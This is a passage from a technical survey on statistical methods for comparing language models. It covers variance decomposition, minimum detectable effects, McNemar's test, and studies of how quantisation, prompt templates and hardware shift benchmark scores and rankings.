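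Li and colleagues account for this in their study of safety benchmarks by comparing the share due to the model with the combined share of the main effects of template, decoding and number of solved examples, and by reporting the model's interactions separately. They treat the comparison as a rough guide because those interactions were large throughout.

The method also tests whether the differences between models are larger than noise would produce. The test statistic, F, is the variation between models divided by the leftover variation, each adjusted for the number of independent values behind it. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, calculated F for six models with 6 or 7 billion weights that answered the same 1,497 questions. Ignoring which answers belonged to the same question gave an F of 2.90. Treating each question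 as a block stopped differences in difficulty from counting as noise, which cut the leftover variance by about a third and raised F to 4.45.

A large F shows only that some models differ. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly in separate paired tests, but only three still did after Mandujano Reyes corrected for the number of tests.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. Suppose a new template raises one model from 50% to 55% and another from 90% to 95%. Measured in percentage points, there is no interaction. But the first model's errors have fallen by a tenth and the second's by half, and on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the gains are 0.20 and 0.75. Statisticians often prefer this scale for right-or-wrong answers because percentages can't go above 100. A rank reversal, where the template changes which model scores higher, is an interaction on any scale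 that preserves the order of scores.

### Fixed levels and samples from a population

A factor is fixed if the evaluator wants to know about the particular levels in the study, and random if the levels are a sample from a larger population that the conclusion should cover. A mixed-effects model includes both kinds. It estimates a separate effect for each level of a fixed factor. For a random factor, it estimates how much the effect varies across levels, and this variation adds to the uncertainty of the result.

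The same factor can be fixed or random. A company that will always use one prompt template should treat the template as fixed. An evaluator who writes ten paraphrases to represent the ways people might ask a question should treat them as random. GPU type is fixed in a comparison of the A100 with the H100, but the servers that a commercial service assigns are better treated as random.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random, and models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) measures how option labels and separators affect accuracy on questions about images, so it instead treats these prompt features as fixed and each combination of model and dataset as random. Both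 choices suit the purposes of the studies.

Calling a factor random doesn't make its levels a good sample. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three types of prompt as a sample of commonly used strategies, but three levels give very little information about a population. Even if their effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. Li and colleagues chose their settings from existing practice and avoid the problem by making no claims about a wider population.

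The levels of a factor also have to be versions of the same thing. Messing tested five prompt wordings on MMLU, but many responses to one wording were cut off because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Without that wording, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the overall score. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised this to 70%. Messing therefore requires all the wordings in a sample to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method, and treats changes to these as separate factors.

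The same question arises for benchmark questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because they treat the benchmark's questions as a sample. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

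Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with a generalised linear mixed model, which extends mixed-effects models to outcomes such as right-or-wrong answers. This method often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but they were less consistent on individual questions about formal logic than on questions about small tables. Evaluators could add precision, template and hardware as terms in the statistical model.

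A mixed model needs a term for each question to benefit from giving language models the same questions. Mandujano Reyes first fitted one that grouped questions only by subject. The standard error of the difference between two language models was 1.57 percentage points, about the same as if they had answered different questions. Adding a term for each question, nested within its subject, reduced the standard error to 1.30 points.

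### Generalisability theory

Generalisability theory, which comes from psychological testing, uses the estimated variances to work out how reliable a measurement is and how to improve it. The researcher first chooses the things to be told apart, called the object of measurement. In a model comparison, these are the models, while items, templates and machines are facets, or sources of error.

Suppose all the models answer the same n_I items with the same n_T templates. The error variance that matters for comparing them is

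σ²(δ) = σ²(MT)/n_T + σ²(MI)/n_I + σ²(MTI, ε)/(n_T × n_I)

where I stands for items. Every term involves the model, for the same reason that shared main effects cancel in a difference. Those main effects count only when someone needs the absolute score to be right.

The formula shows why more questions can't make up for having only one template. If the model-by-template effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of at least √(2 × 2²) = 2.8 points with one template, even with unlimited questions. With four templates, the minimum falls to 1.4 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks that use language models as judges, where different judges may favour different systems, and calls adding items "futile" against this kind of error.

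A generalisability coefficient then compares the real differences between models with the error:

G = σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + σ²(δ))

G is close to 1 when the measurement separates the models reliably and close to 0 when error dominates. It depends on σ²(M), the variance between models, which is hard to estimate from only a few models. Gringras tested six models and obtained a G of 0.25 for a combined safety score, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The combined score could therefore be anywhere from useless to very reliable for telling the models apart.

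## How many questions and repeated runs are needed?

An evaluator who runs each of two models once may need almost 20,000 questions to have a good chance of detecting a 1-point difference between them. Detecting a 1-point loss from quantising a model takes only about 8,000, because two versions of one model disagree on fewer questions than two different models do. With the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, an evaluator can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between two models. Repeated runs can help a lot when the models sample their answers at random. But neither more questions nor more runs can make up for testing only one prompt template.

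### Four sources of noise

A score could have come out differently for four reasons, and collecting more data helps with only some of them.

| Source of noise | Shrinks with more items? | Shrinks with more runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the benchmark happens to contain | Yes | No |
| Random sampling of tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding errors that vary between runs of one configuration | Yes | Yes |
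| Which configuration the evaluator chose | No | No |

With N items, C configurations and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(items)/N + [σ²(sampling) + σ²(rounding)]/(N × C × R) + σ²(configuration)/C

The last term is the amount by which a template or machine shifts the whole score, and only testing more configurations reduces it. (A configuration also changes individual answers, but those changes largely average out over many items.)

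Rounding errors usually add less noise than sampling, but they remain under greedy decoding. When Kübler and colleagues repeated an identical run of Llama-3.1-8B, 331 marks changed, 328 of them on one set of 5,000 mathematics problems. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variation under greedy decoding. Its models' scores across 30 runs overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each could reverse their ranking.

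On a commercial service, the effects of sampling and rounding are hard to tell apart. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for unusual uses of plastic bottles. Differences between one model's answers to the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variance, but this share includes any effects of server load or software updates.

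Published error bars often cover only some of these sources of variation. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and these intervals separate four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals no longer separated any of the pairs.

More data can make an incomplete error bar more misleading. Messing ran simulations of chatbot comparisons in which a language model picks the better answer. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, less often than at 100, because the interval had narrowed around the result of a single configuration.

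### When repeated runs help

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repeated runs added little information. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval around a score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. After five runs each, the scores in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were still too close to tell the models apart.

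*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to contradict this. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. The table gives Wang's estimates, in percentage points, for two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
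|---|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Scores treated as independent, many runs averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired comparison, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired comparison, many runs averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Temperature explains part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, while Wang found that sampling noise tends to dominate between 0.7 and 1.

The other part is that Zhou and colleagues' percentages describe a single model's score, whereas Wang's describe the difference between two models' scores. When two models answer the same questions, most of the variation in difficulty cancels, but the sampling noise of both models remains. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, the sampling variance was 0.34 times the variance between problems. If two such models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.8 across problems, the problems contribute 2 × (1 − 0.8)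 = 0.4 to the variance of the difference and sampling contributes 2 × 0.34 = 0.68, both in units of the variance between problems. Averaging away the sampling noise would then narrow the interval by 39%, compared with 14% for a single model.

If unused questions are available, running a new one is better than repeating an old one, because the new question reduces both kinds of noise. In Messing's simulations with MMLU, running every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a plan that used the same budget on new questions first, then on new prompt templates once the questions ran out.

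Repeated runs make more sense when new questions are expensive or unavailable. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, if writing and checking a new question costs 100 times as much as generating one answer, five or six runs per question give the most precise score for a fixed budget.

### The smallest difference a test can reliably detect

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard sample-size calculation to comparisons between a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version. For each of m items, let D be 1 if only the 16-bit version is right, −1 if only the 4-bit version is right, and 0 if they get the same mark. The true average of D is the difference in accuracy, δ. D² is 1 on the share ρ of items where the marks disagree and 0 on the rest, so

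Var(D) = ρ − δ² ≤ ρ

and the standard error of the measured difference is at most √(ρ/m).

At the 5% significance level, a measured difference counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is therefore at most

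(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × √(ρ/m) = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(ρ/m) = 2.80 × √(ρ/m)

where α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. With 100 items and ρ = 0.10, this comes to 2.80 × √0.001, or 8.9 percentage points.

| Items | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 14.0 points |
| 198 | 4.5 points | 6.3 points | 10.0 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 6.3 points |
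| Items needed to detect 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 19,600 |

Zhuang and colleagues assume ρ = 0.10 for 4-bit quantisation, which is realistic. Kübler and colleagues measured 12.6% for a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B and 10.6% for a 4-bit Mistral Small, although Llama's figure rose to 18.9% on mathematics problems.

Two different models usually disagree more often. Wang found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of D for two models with similar scores is about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. The variance is therefore about 0.25 at 50% accuracy (the table's last column) and 0.09 at 90%.

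*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a difference smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still be significant. With 500 items and ρ = 0.10, a measured difference of 2.8 points is enough. In the same paper, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points on the same number of items, because the configurations behind the smaller gain disagreed much less often (lower ρ).

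The calculation assumes that the items are independent, but benchmarks often include several questions drawn from one passage or generated from one template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends widening the interval around a score by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)r), where V is the number of items per source and r is the correlation between results from the same source. With 100 items from 20 sources and r = 0.3, the factor is about 1.5, so the 100 items give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

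### A pilot study of 4-bit models

Zhuang and colleagues illustrate their formula with four older models, OPT-2.7B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran each in FP16 and in the 4-bit format NF4 on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest change was a drop of 3.2 points for OPT on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The other 15 changes were 1.4 points or less.

The drop of 3.2 points is below the 4.0-point threshold for ρ = 0.10 but above the 2.8-point threshold for ρ = 0.05. Zhuang and colleagues can't say which threshold applies, because they didn't keep the marks for individual questions, so they couldn't measure ρ or run a paired test. OPT and Pythia scored only 24% to 27% on two of the benchmarks, about what guessing would give, so quantisation had little room to lower their scores there. For the two larger models, all eight changes were losses of 0.4 to 0.8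 points. These may reflect a small real loss, but 500 questions are far too few to confirm it.

In a separate test on MMLU, switching between three prompt templates moved scores by 2 to 10 points. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should fix the template before measuring the effect of quantisation. The advice is sound, but this test is weak evidence for it because it used only 50 questions per template, so each question was worth 2 points. For 50 items and ρ = 0.10, their formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 12.5 points, larger than any template effect they saw.

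The formula also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt at the same precision. This assumption fails when a different GPU or batch size changes the output tokens, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' greedy decoding runs. Such changes add to the disagreement between two configurations, so an evaluator who takes ρ from a study with more stable outputs will plan for too few items.

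### McNemar's test

Once the results are in, McNemar's test shows whether a difference could be due to chance. It uses only the discordant items, those that one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two are equally accurate, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. Let b be the number that favour one configuration and c the number that favour the other. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the exact form of the test as

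p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

with a maximum of 1.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) applied the test to a model with 7 billion weights that had to use software tools in 67 Polish-language tasks.

| | 4-bit right | 4-bit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **8-bit right** | 26 | 4 |
| **8-bit wrong** | 8 | 29 |

The 4-bit version solved 34 tasks and the 8-bit version 30, a difference of 6 points. The 4-bit version solved eight tasks that the 8-bit version failed, and the 8-bit version solved four that the 4-bit version failed, making 12 discordant tasks. The chance of four or fewer heads in 12 coin tosses is 794/4,096, or 19.4%. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.39, so the difference could easily be chance. Between the 8-bit version and a 2-bit version, the discordant tasks split 21 to 1, which gives p = 0.00001.

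With enough items, the test can detect small effects. When Kübler and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B an 8-bit cache, 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. The score fell by only 0.79 points, but p was 0.00002 in a one-sided test, which they used because they only wanted to know whether the model had become worse. Treating the two scores as independent would have more than doubled the estimated standard error.

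Questions on which both models get the same mark don't affect the comparison, so an evaluator can save computing time by leaving out those whose marks are unlikely to differ. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times, with random sampling, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and dropped the questions whose mark never changed. This removed more than 40% of the benchmark but kept 86% of the questions on which the 4-bit version's mark differed. The method suits comparisons between versions of one model, but with two different models it could drop useful questions, because one model may always get a question right that the other always gets wrong.

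### Why interactions need more data

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether quantisation harms model B more than model A. Each model's loss is a difference between two scores, with a variance of ρ/m. The interaction is the difference between the two losses, so its variance is 2ρ/m if their errors are unrelated. The main effect of precision is the average of the two losses, with a variance of ρ/(2m). Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many items as detecting a main effect of the same size, and an interaction half as large takes 16 times as many.

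With ρ = 0.10 for both models, detecting a 1-point main effect of precision requires 3,920 items in each configuration, and detecting a 1-point interaction requires 15,680. With 500 items, the smallest interaction that the evaluator could reliably detect is 5.6 points. That test would probably miss the difference between a model that loses 1 point at 4-bit precision and one that loses 4 points.

If the two models disagree on 25% of the items in each format, detecting a 1-point average lead of one over the other also takes 15,680 items.

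### Correcting for many comparisons

A factorial design gives the evaluator many differences to test, and some will look significant by chance. If none of the differences is real, 40 tests at the 5% level will produce two significant results on average. The chance of at least one significant result is 87% if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 tests a p-value has to be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Keeping 80% power at this threshold takes about 2.1 times as many items as a single test at 0.05. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next smallest with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* used Holm's method for 40 paired comparisons.

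The Polish study compared six precisions for each of three models, which gives 45 pairs, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 7-billion-weight model's collapse at 2 bits is clear enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction. The study also found that the 4-bit version of an 11-billion-weight model differed significantly from the versions just above and below it in precision, but that result is much less certain.

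Another way to limit false positives is to run fewer tests. Kübler and colleagues add up the discordant items from all their benchmarks and test the totals once. Because this can hide a loss on one small benchmark, they also run two tests more sensitive to such losses, and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. By this rule, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights is significantly worse than the original (p = 0.013), though it lost only 0.11 points overall. The main reason is GPQA, where 17 marks went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right. But Kübler and colleagues tested ten variants of this model, and a Bonferroni correction for all ten would lower the threshold to 0.005. The version with 8-bit weights would then no longer count as significantly worse, while the one with 4-bit weights and the one with the 8-bit cache still would.

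## What have studies that crossed these factors found?

In studies that vary several conditions together, changing the prompt template or the scoring method usually affects scores more than reducing precision from 16 bits to 4. When models are of similar quality, the top-ranked model often depends on the combination of settings. No published study appears to have crossed precision, hardware and prompt template on the same models, so how the three interact is unknown.

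### How often the leading model changes

In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks related to safety. Two of these were TruthfulQA and BBQ. The others were ToxiGen, which tests whether a model recognises implied hate speech, XSTest, which tests whether it refuses harmless requests, and CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes. The study crossed four factors:

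- **Prompt template:** a bare question, a question with a role for the model, a detailed multiple-choice instruction, or a request to think step by step.
- **Decoding:** greedy, or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.
- **Worked examples:** none, three or five.
- **Scoring method:** extracting a label from a written answer, or comparing the probabilities of the options.

Comparing probabilities involves no decoding, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations with written answers and 4 × 3 = 12 with probabilities. Each model therefore has 48 scores on each of four benchmarks, and 12 on CrowS-Pairs, which can be scored only with probabilities. The three models have 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores in total.

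To measure how often the settings decide which of two models leads, the study defines a flip rate. Let N₊ be the number of configurations in which model A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and |C| the number of configurations altogether. Then

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

If A leads in 25 of 48 configurations and B in 23, the flip rate is 23/48, or 47.9%. The maximum is 50%, and a rate of zero means no choice of settings reverses the order. With a 25 to 23 split, two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree about the better model 51% of the time.

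The table gives the highest flip rate of any pair of models, in per cent. The number in brackets is how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred. The last column leaves out the step-by-step template and the temperature of 0.7, because Li and colleagues considered these less typical of how people run such benchmarks.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Without the less usual settings |
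|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 (5) | 36.1 (4) | 0 (1) | 40.7 (4) |
| BBQ | 43.8 (4) | 25.0 (3) | 8.3 (2) | 40.7 (3) |
| ToxiGen | 35.4 (5) | 36.1 (5) | 41.7 (3) | 44.4 (4) |
| XSTest | 29.2 (6) | 36.1 (6) | 16.7 (3) | 33.3 (5) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0 (3) | – | 25.0 (3) | 0 (2) |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings. Five were still possible when the temperature of 0.7 was excluded.

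The scoring method explains part of the result on TruthfulQA. The models ranked in the same order in all 12 configurations where the evaluator compared probabilities. With written answers, one model in the closest pair led in 23 configurations and the other in 13. If the second model also led in all 12 probability configurations, the total would be 23 to 25, which matches the 47.9%. An evaluator who used only written answers could still have reversed the order by changing the template, the decoding or the examples.

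The flip rate overstates how serious some of these reversals are, because it counts even a one-question lead. Each benchmark had only 292 to 295 questions, and the models' scores were close. On ToxiGen, for example, their averages over all configurations were 81.1%, 79.8% and 75.7%. Requiring a 2-point lead in each direction, as Sclar and colleagues did, would give lower rates.

Failures to extract the answer are not the main cause. With the step-by-step template, the software found no label in 12% of the ToxiGen answers on average, and in 52% in the worst configuration. But after Li and colleagues removed every configuration in which any model's extraction rate fell below 95%, the ToxiGen flip rate was 36.1% and all six orders still occurred on XSTest.

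An earlier version of the study shows that testing many configurations doesn't protect against a fault in code they all share. The software shortened long prompts by cutting off the end, which removed the question. Correcting this and seven other faults changed individual scores by up to 51 percentage points. Yi's average rose by 3.5 points, while Qwen's and Mistral's fell by 1 point or less, so the faults had also distorted the comparison between models.

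Larger models were less sensitive to the settings on some benchmarks but not on others. In a small follow-up with two templates and both scoring methods, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores fell from 34.6 points for the 7B model to 6.8 for the 32B model on XSTest, but rose from 49.4 to 63.1 on TruthfulQA. Yi's 9B and 34B models showed the same pattern.

### Variation from interactions

Li and colleagues also used analysis of variance to divide the variation in the written-answer scores. The table gives the shares in per cent. The "settings" column combines the main effects of template, decoding and number of examples. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other three.

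| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Two-way interactions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 25.4 | 18.7 | 41.0 | 14.9 |
| BBQ | 9.1 | 34.7 | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| ToxiGen | 1.8 | 26.6 | 48.4 | 23.2 |
| XSTest | 9.3 | 22.2 | 53.9 | 14.6 |

On every benchmark, interactions account for more of the variation (41% to 54%) than the model or the settings do. The average effect of each template and decoding setting would therefore be a poor predictor of individual scores.

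This share includes interactions between two settings, such as template and decoding. These interactions cancel when two models are compared in the same configuration. The 41% to 54% is therefore an upper limit on the contribution of two-way interactions that involve the model.

The share of score variation explained by the model depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. On ToxiGen, the settings explain 14.9 times as much variation as the model does, mainly because the three models score almost the same. Adding a much weaker model would have reduced the ratio. When Li and colleagues repeatedly resampled the configurations, the ratio ranged from 3.2 to 249.

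### Precision combined with other conditions

The main grid used only the 4-bit format NF4. In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran the three models in BF16 on all five benchmarks, with two templates, both scoring methods where possible, greedy decoding and no worked examples. This gave 54 scores to compare with the corresponding 4-bit scores.

The median change was 1.7 points, but five scores changed by more than 5 points and two by more than 10. The two largest changes came from Yi with the bare-question template and probability scoring, and the 4-bit version did better in both. It scored 70.5% on XSTest, against 49.8% in BF16, and 71.9% on ToxiGen, against 53.9%.

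The 20.7-point change may only reflect a preference for one label, rather than a large effect of precision on ability. In the main grid, every model's lowest score on both benchmarks was 50.5%, which suggests that a model can get about half the marks by always giving the same label. Yi's two BF16 scores are close to that level. If a model is nearly undecided between two labels, a small change in its weights can shift many answers.

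In 17 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, template and scoring method, the three models ranked in the same order in 4 bits as in BF16. In the exception, on ToxiGen, Qwen led Yi in 4 bits but trailed it in BF16. Precision changed the ranking much less often than the other settings did, though the test covered only a small part of the grid.

Neither test included hardware as a factor. The BF16 runs used a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, while Li and colleagues designed the 4-bit grid for consumer machines with about 16 gigabytes. The GPU may therefore have changed along with the precision. The pilot study by Zhuang and colleagues has a similar weakness, since its two larger models needed an A100 in FP16 but fitted on a smaller T4 in 4 bits.

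*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) crossed precision with the difficulty of a memory task. Each prompt gives a person's mood, job or favourite colour, replaces it many times and asks for the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini answered the same prompts at FP16, 8-bit and 4-bit precision, with greedy decoding. The table gives each model's results at a value count where its scores were well away from 0% and 100%.

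| Model and number of values | FP16 (%) | 8-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) | Only FP16 right / only 8-bit right | Only FP16 right / only 4-bit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 64 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 10 / 7 | 40 / 2 |
| Mistral, 16 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 37.4 | 46 / 25 | 129 / 50 |
| Phi, 8 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 35 / 14 | 54 / 15 |

The three 4-bit losses are far too large to be due to chance. Pairing the scores helps detect the 8-bit losses. None of the three is significant when the FP16 and 8-bit scores are treated as independent samples, but McNemar's paired test, which uses only the last two columns, gives p = 0.018 for Mistral and 0.004 for Phi. After a Bonferroni correction for all six comparisons in the table, Phi's 8-bit loss is still significant but Mistral's is not.

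Most of this is not visible in the average over the whole study. Qwen's overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 points in 4 bits, because it almost always answered correctly when there were fewer values to remember. Mistral's fell by 3.2 points and Phi's rose by 2.3. The 4-bit loss grew with the number of values when they were words, but not when they were numbers, such as temperatures or stock prices, where it may have shrunk.

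Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati also discovered that, contrary to their intention, the quantisation library had left the final matrix, which turns activations into logits, in full precision at the 4-bit level. Quantising that matrix too changed 4.0% of the answers but made no detectable difference to accuracy. They used one consumer GPU and one quantisation library throughout, so their results don't show whether the losses would be the same with GPTQ or AWQ.

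*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) crossed nine models with three precisions and six temperatures. It covered 161 of the 162 combinations, with about 2,000 responses in each. Its main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got past a model's safety training.

With 4-bit quantisation, this rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models, but rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B. Comparing SmolLM3-3B with one of those seven would therefore give quite different results in FP16 and in 4 bits. Higher temperatures made the decisions of vulnerable models much less consistent, even where the average attack success rate changed little.

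The study also tested quantisation and a high temperature together, and found that their combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if quantisation alone raised the attack success rate by 5 points and a high temperature alone raised it by 3, the two together would typically raise it by less than 8.

One limitation is that every 8-bit model used GPTQ and every 4-bit model used AWQ, so a difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit versions could come from either the number of bits or the quantisation method.

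### Prompt structure in editorial work

*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) tested 20 open models on the work of a scientific journal's office. In the main task, the model had to find 40 violations of a journal's guidelines that had been deliberately placed in an invented manuscript. The study used three prompt structures: a free-form prompt that asked for every violation at once, a checklist that divided the guidelines into eight areas, and a separate request for each area.

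Fourteen models ran with both the free-form prompt and the checklist. Nine found more violations with the checklist, two found fewer and three found none with either. Among the seven that produced usable output with both prompts, the change from free-form to checklist ranged from −2 to +11 violations. These seven cannot include one model that found four violations with the free-form prompt and 19 with the checklist, a change of +15. With the free-form prompt, that model repeated a single finding 358 times.

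Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the largest changes. Ozaki repeated 15 combinations of model, prompt and manuscript with three random seeds. Twelve gave the same score every time, and the other three varied by one violation. But all 40 violations came from one manuscript, so the effect of the checklist could differ on another.

The prompt affected a comparison between two models from one developer. The table gives the number of violations each model found. Easy violations can be found by looking at one place in the manuscript, while hard ones require more, such as comparing two passages or noticing that something is missing.

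| Model and prompt | Easy (of 25) | Hard (of 15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, free-form | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, checklist | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, free-form | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, checklist | 21 | 9 | 30 |

The checklist cut Qwen3.8's lead over Qwen3.6 from six violations to three. It helped Qwen3.6 with both easy and hard violations but Qwen3.8 only with easy ones, so Qwen3.8's lead on the hard ones fell from five to zero.

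Ozaki varied precision within only one family, Qwen3.6-35B, and higher precision did not help. The 8-bit version found one fewer violation than the 4-bit version, and BF16 found seven fewer than the 8-bit version. Whether the drop of seven is statistically significant depends on how many of the same violations the 8-bit and BF16 versions found. If BF16 missed seven that the 8-bit version found, and found nothing new, McNemar's test would give p = 0.016. If it missed ten and found three new ones, p would be 0.09.

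The effect of precision may also depend on the prompt. With the free-form prompt, the 8-bit version found 26 violations. If the loss of seven refers to this prompt, BF16 found 19, and its score of 30 with the checklist would be a gain of 11, the top of the range above. The 4-bit version's free-form score is less clear. A loss of one violation from 4-bit to 8-bit implies that the 4-bit version found 27, but Ozaki gives 25 as its best score.

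Several other conditions varied along with the models:

- **Prompts.** Only seven of the 17 models in the main task tried the version with a separate request for each area. The overall rankings use each model's best score, which favours models that had more attempts.
- **Engine version.** Two models were too new for the installed version of Ollama and ran in a later one. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, found eight more violations than an older 4-bit Qwen model, and some of that gain could come from the software.
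- **Precision.** Outside the Qwen3.6-35B family, different models ran in different formats.

All the tasks ran on one type of workstation, Nvidia's DGX Spark. Ozaki connected a second machine only to measure speed. Splitting a model between the two made it read prompts 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, but writing the answer took most of the time, so a typical run of the guideline task would finish only about 1% sooner. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read the weights, probably limits the writing speed, but Ozaki did not vary it and so does not claim it is the main limit.

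Each request had a time limit of one hour, so a faster machine could have changed a few scores. Of the 62 runs of the guideline task, 12 found no violations, and two of these had run out of time. Another three had used up their token limit before giving an answer, which faster hardware would not have prevented.

### One change at a time

*Evaluation is All You Need* covers more conditions than most of the factorial studies, but it changes them one at a time. Its main experiments used four reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The baseline averaged 64 random samples per question and ran in vLLM on Nvidia H800 GPUs.

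| Change from the baseline | Size of the change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| None (a second run of the baseline) | 0 to 1.4 |
| Two GPUs instead of one | Less than 2 |
| Instruction before the question instead of after it | Less than 2 |
| Another version of the AIME questions, with diagrams described differently or left out | Up to 3.9 |
| Different order of options or position of the correct answer, GPQA-Diamond | Mostly more than 5 |

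The effects of the number of GPUs and the instruction's position may be due to chance. The paper compares each change with the difference between two baseline averages, each over 64 runs, and two averages can agree by luck. On AIME'24, both averages for the smallest model were 31.2%, although its single runs ranged from 20.0% to 43.3%. The standard deviation of those single runs is about 6 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Changes of up to 2 points would therefore not be surprising even if the setting had no effect.

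The position of the correct answer had a much clearer effect. The baseline always put the correct answer first, as option A, and scores fell when that answer was anywhere else. All four models' baseline scores on GPQA-Diamond were also 2.2 to 6.5 points higher than those DeepSeek had published. The fixed position probably explains at least part of this difference.

This study varied one condition at a time, so it can't measure interactions between conditions. Unlike most of the other studies, it does allow a rough comparison of the sizes of several effects in the same models.

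### What each study crossed

In this table, "crossed" means the researchers combined every level of the condition with every level of the study's other crossed factors, except where a combination was impossible or missing.

| Study | Precision | Hardware | Prompt template | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main grid | Fixed at 4 bits | Not a factor | Crossed, 4 levels | Decoding, examples and scoring crossed |
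| Li and colleagues, precision test | Crossed, 2 levels | May have changed with precision | Crossed, 2 levels | Scoring crossed |
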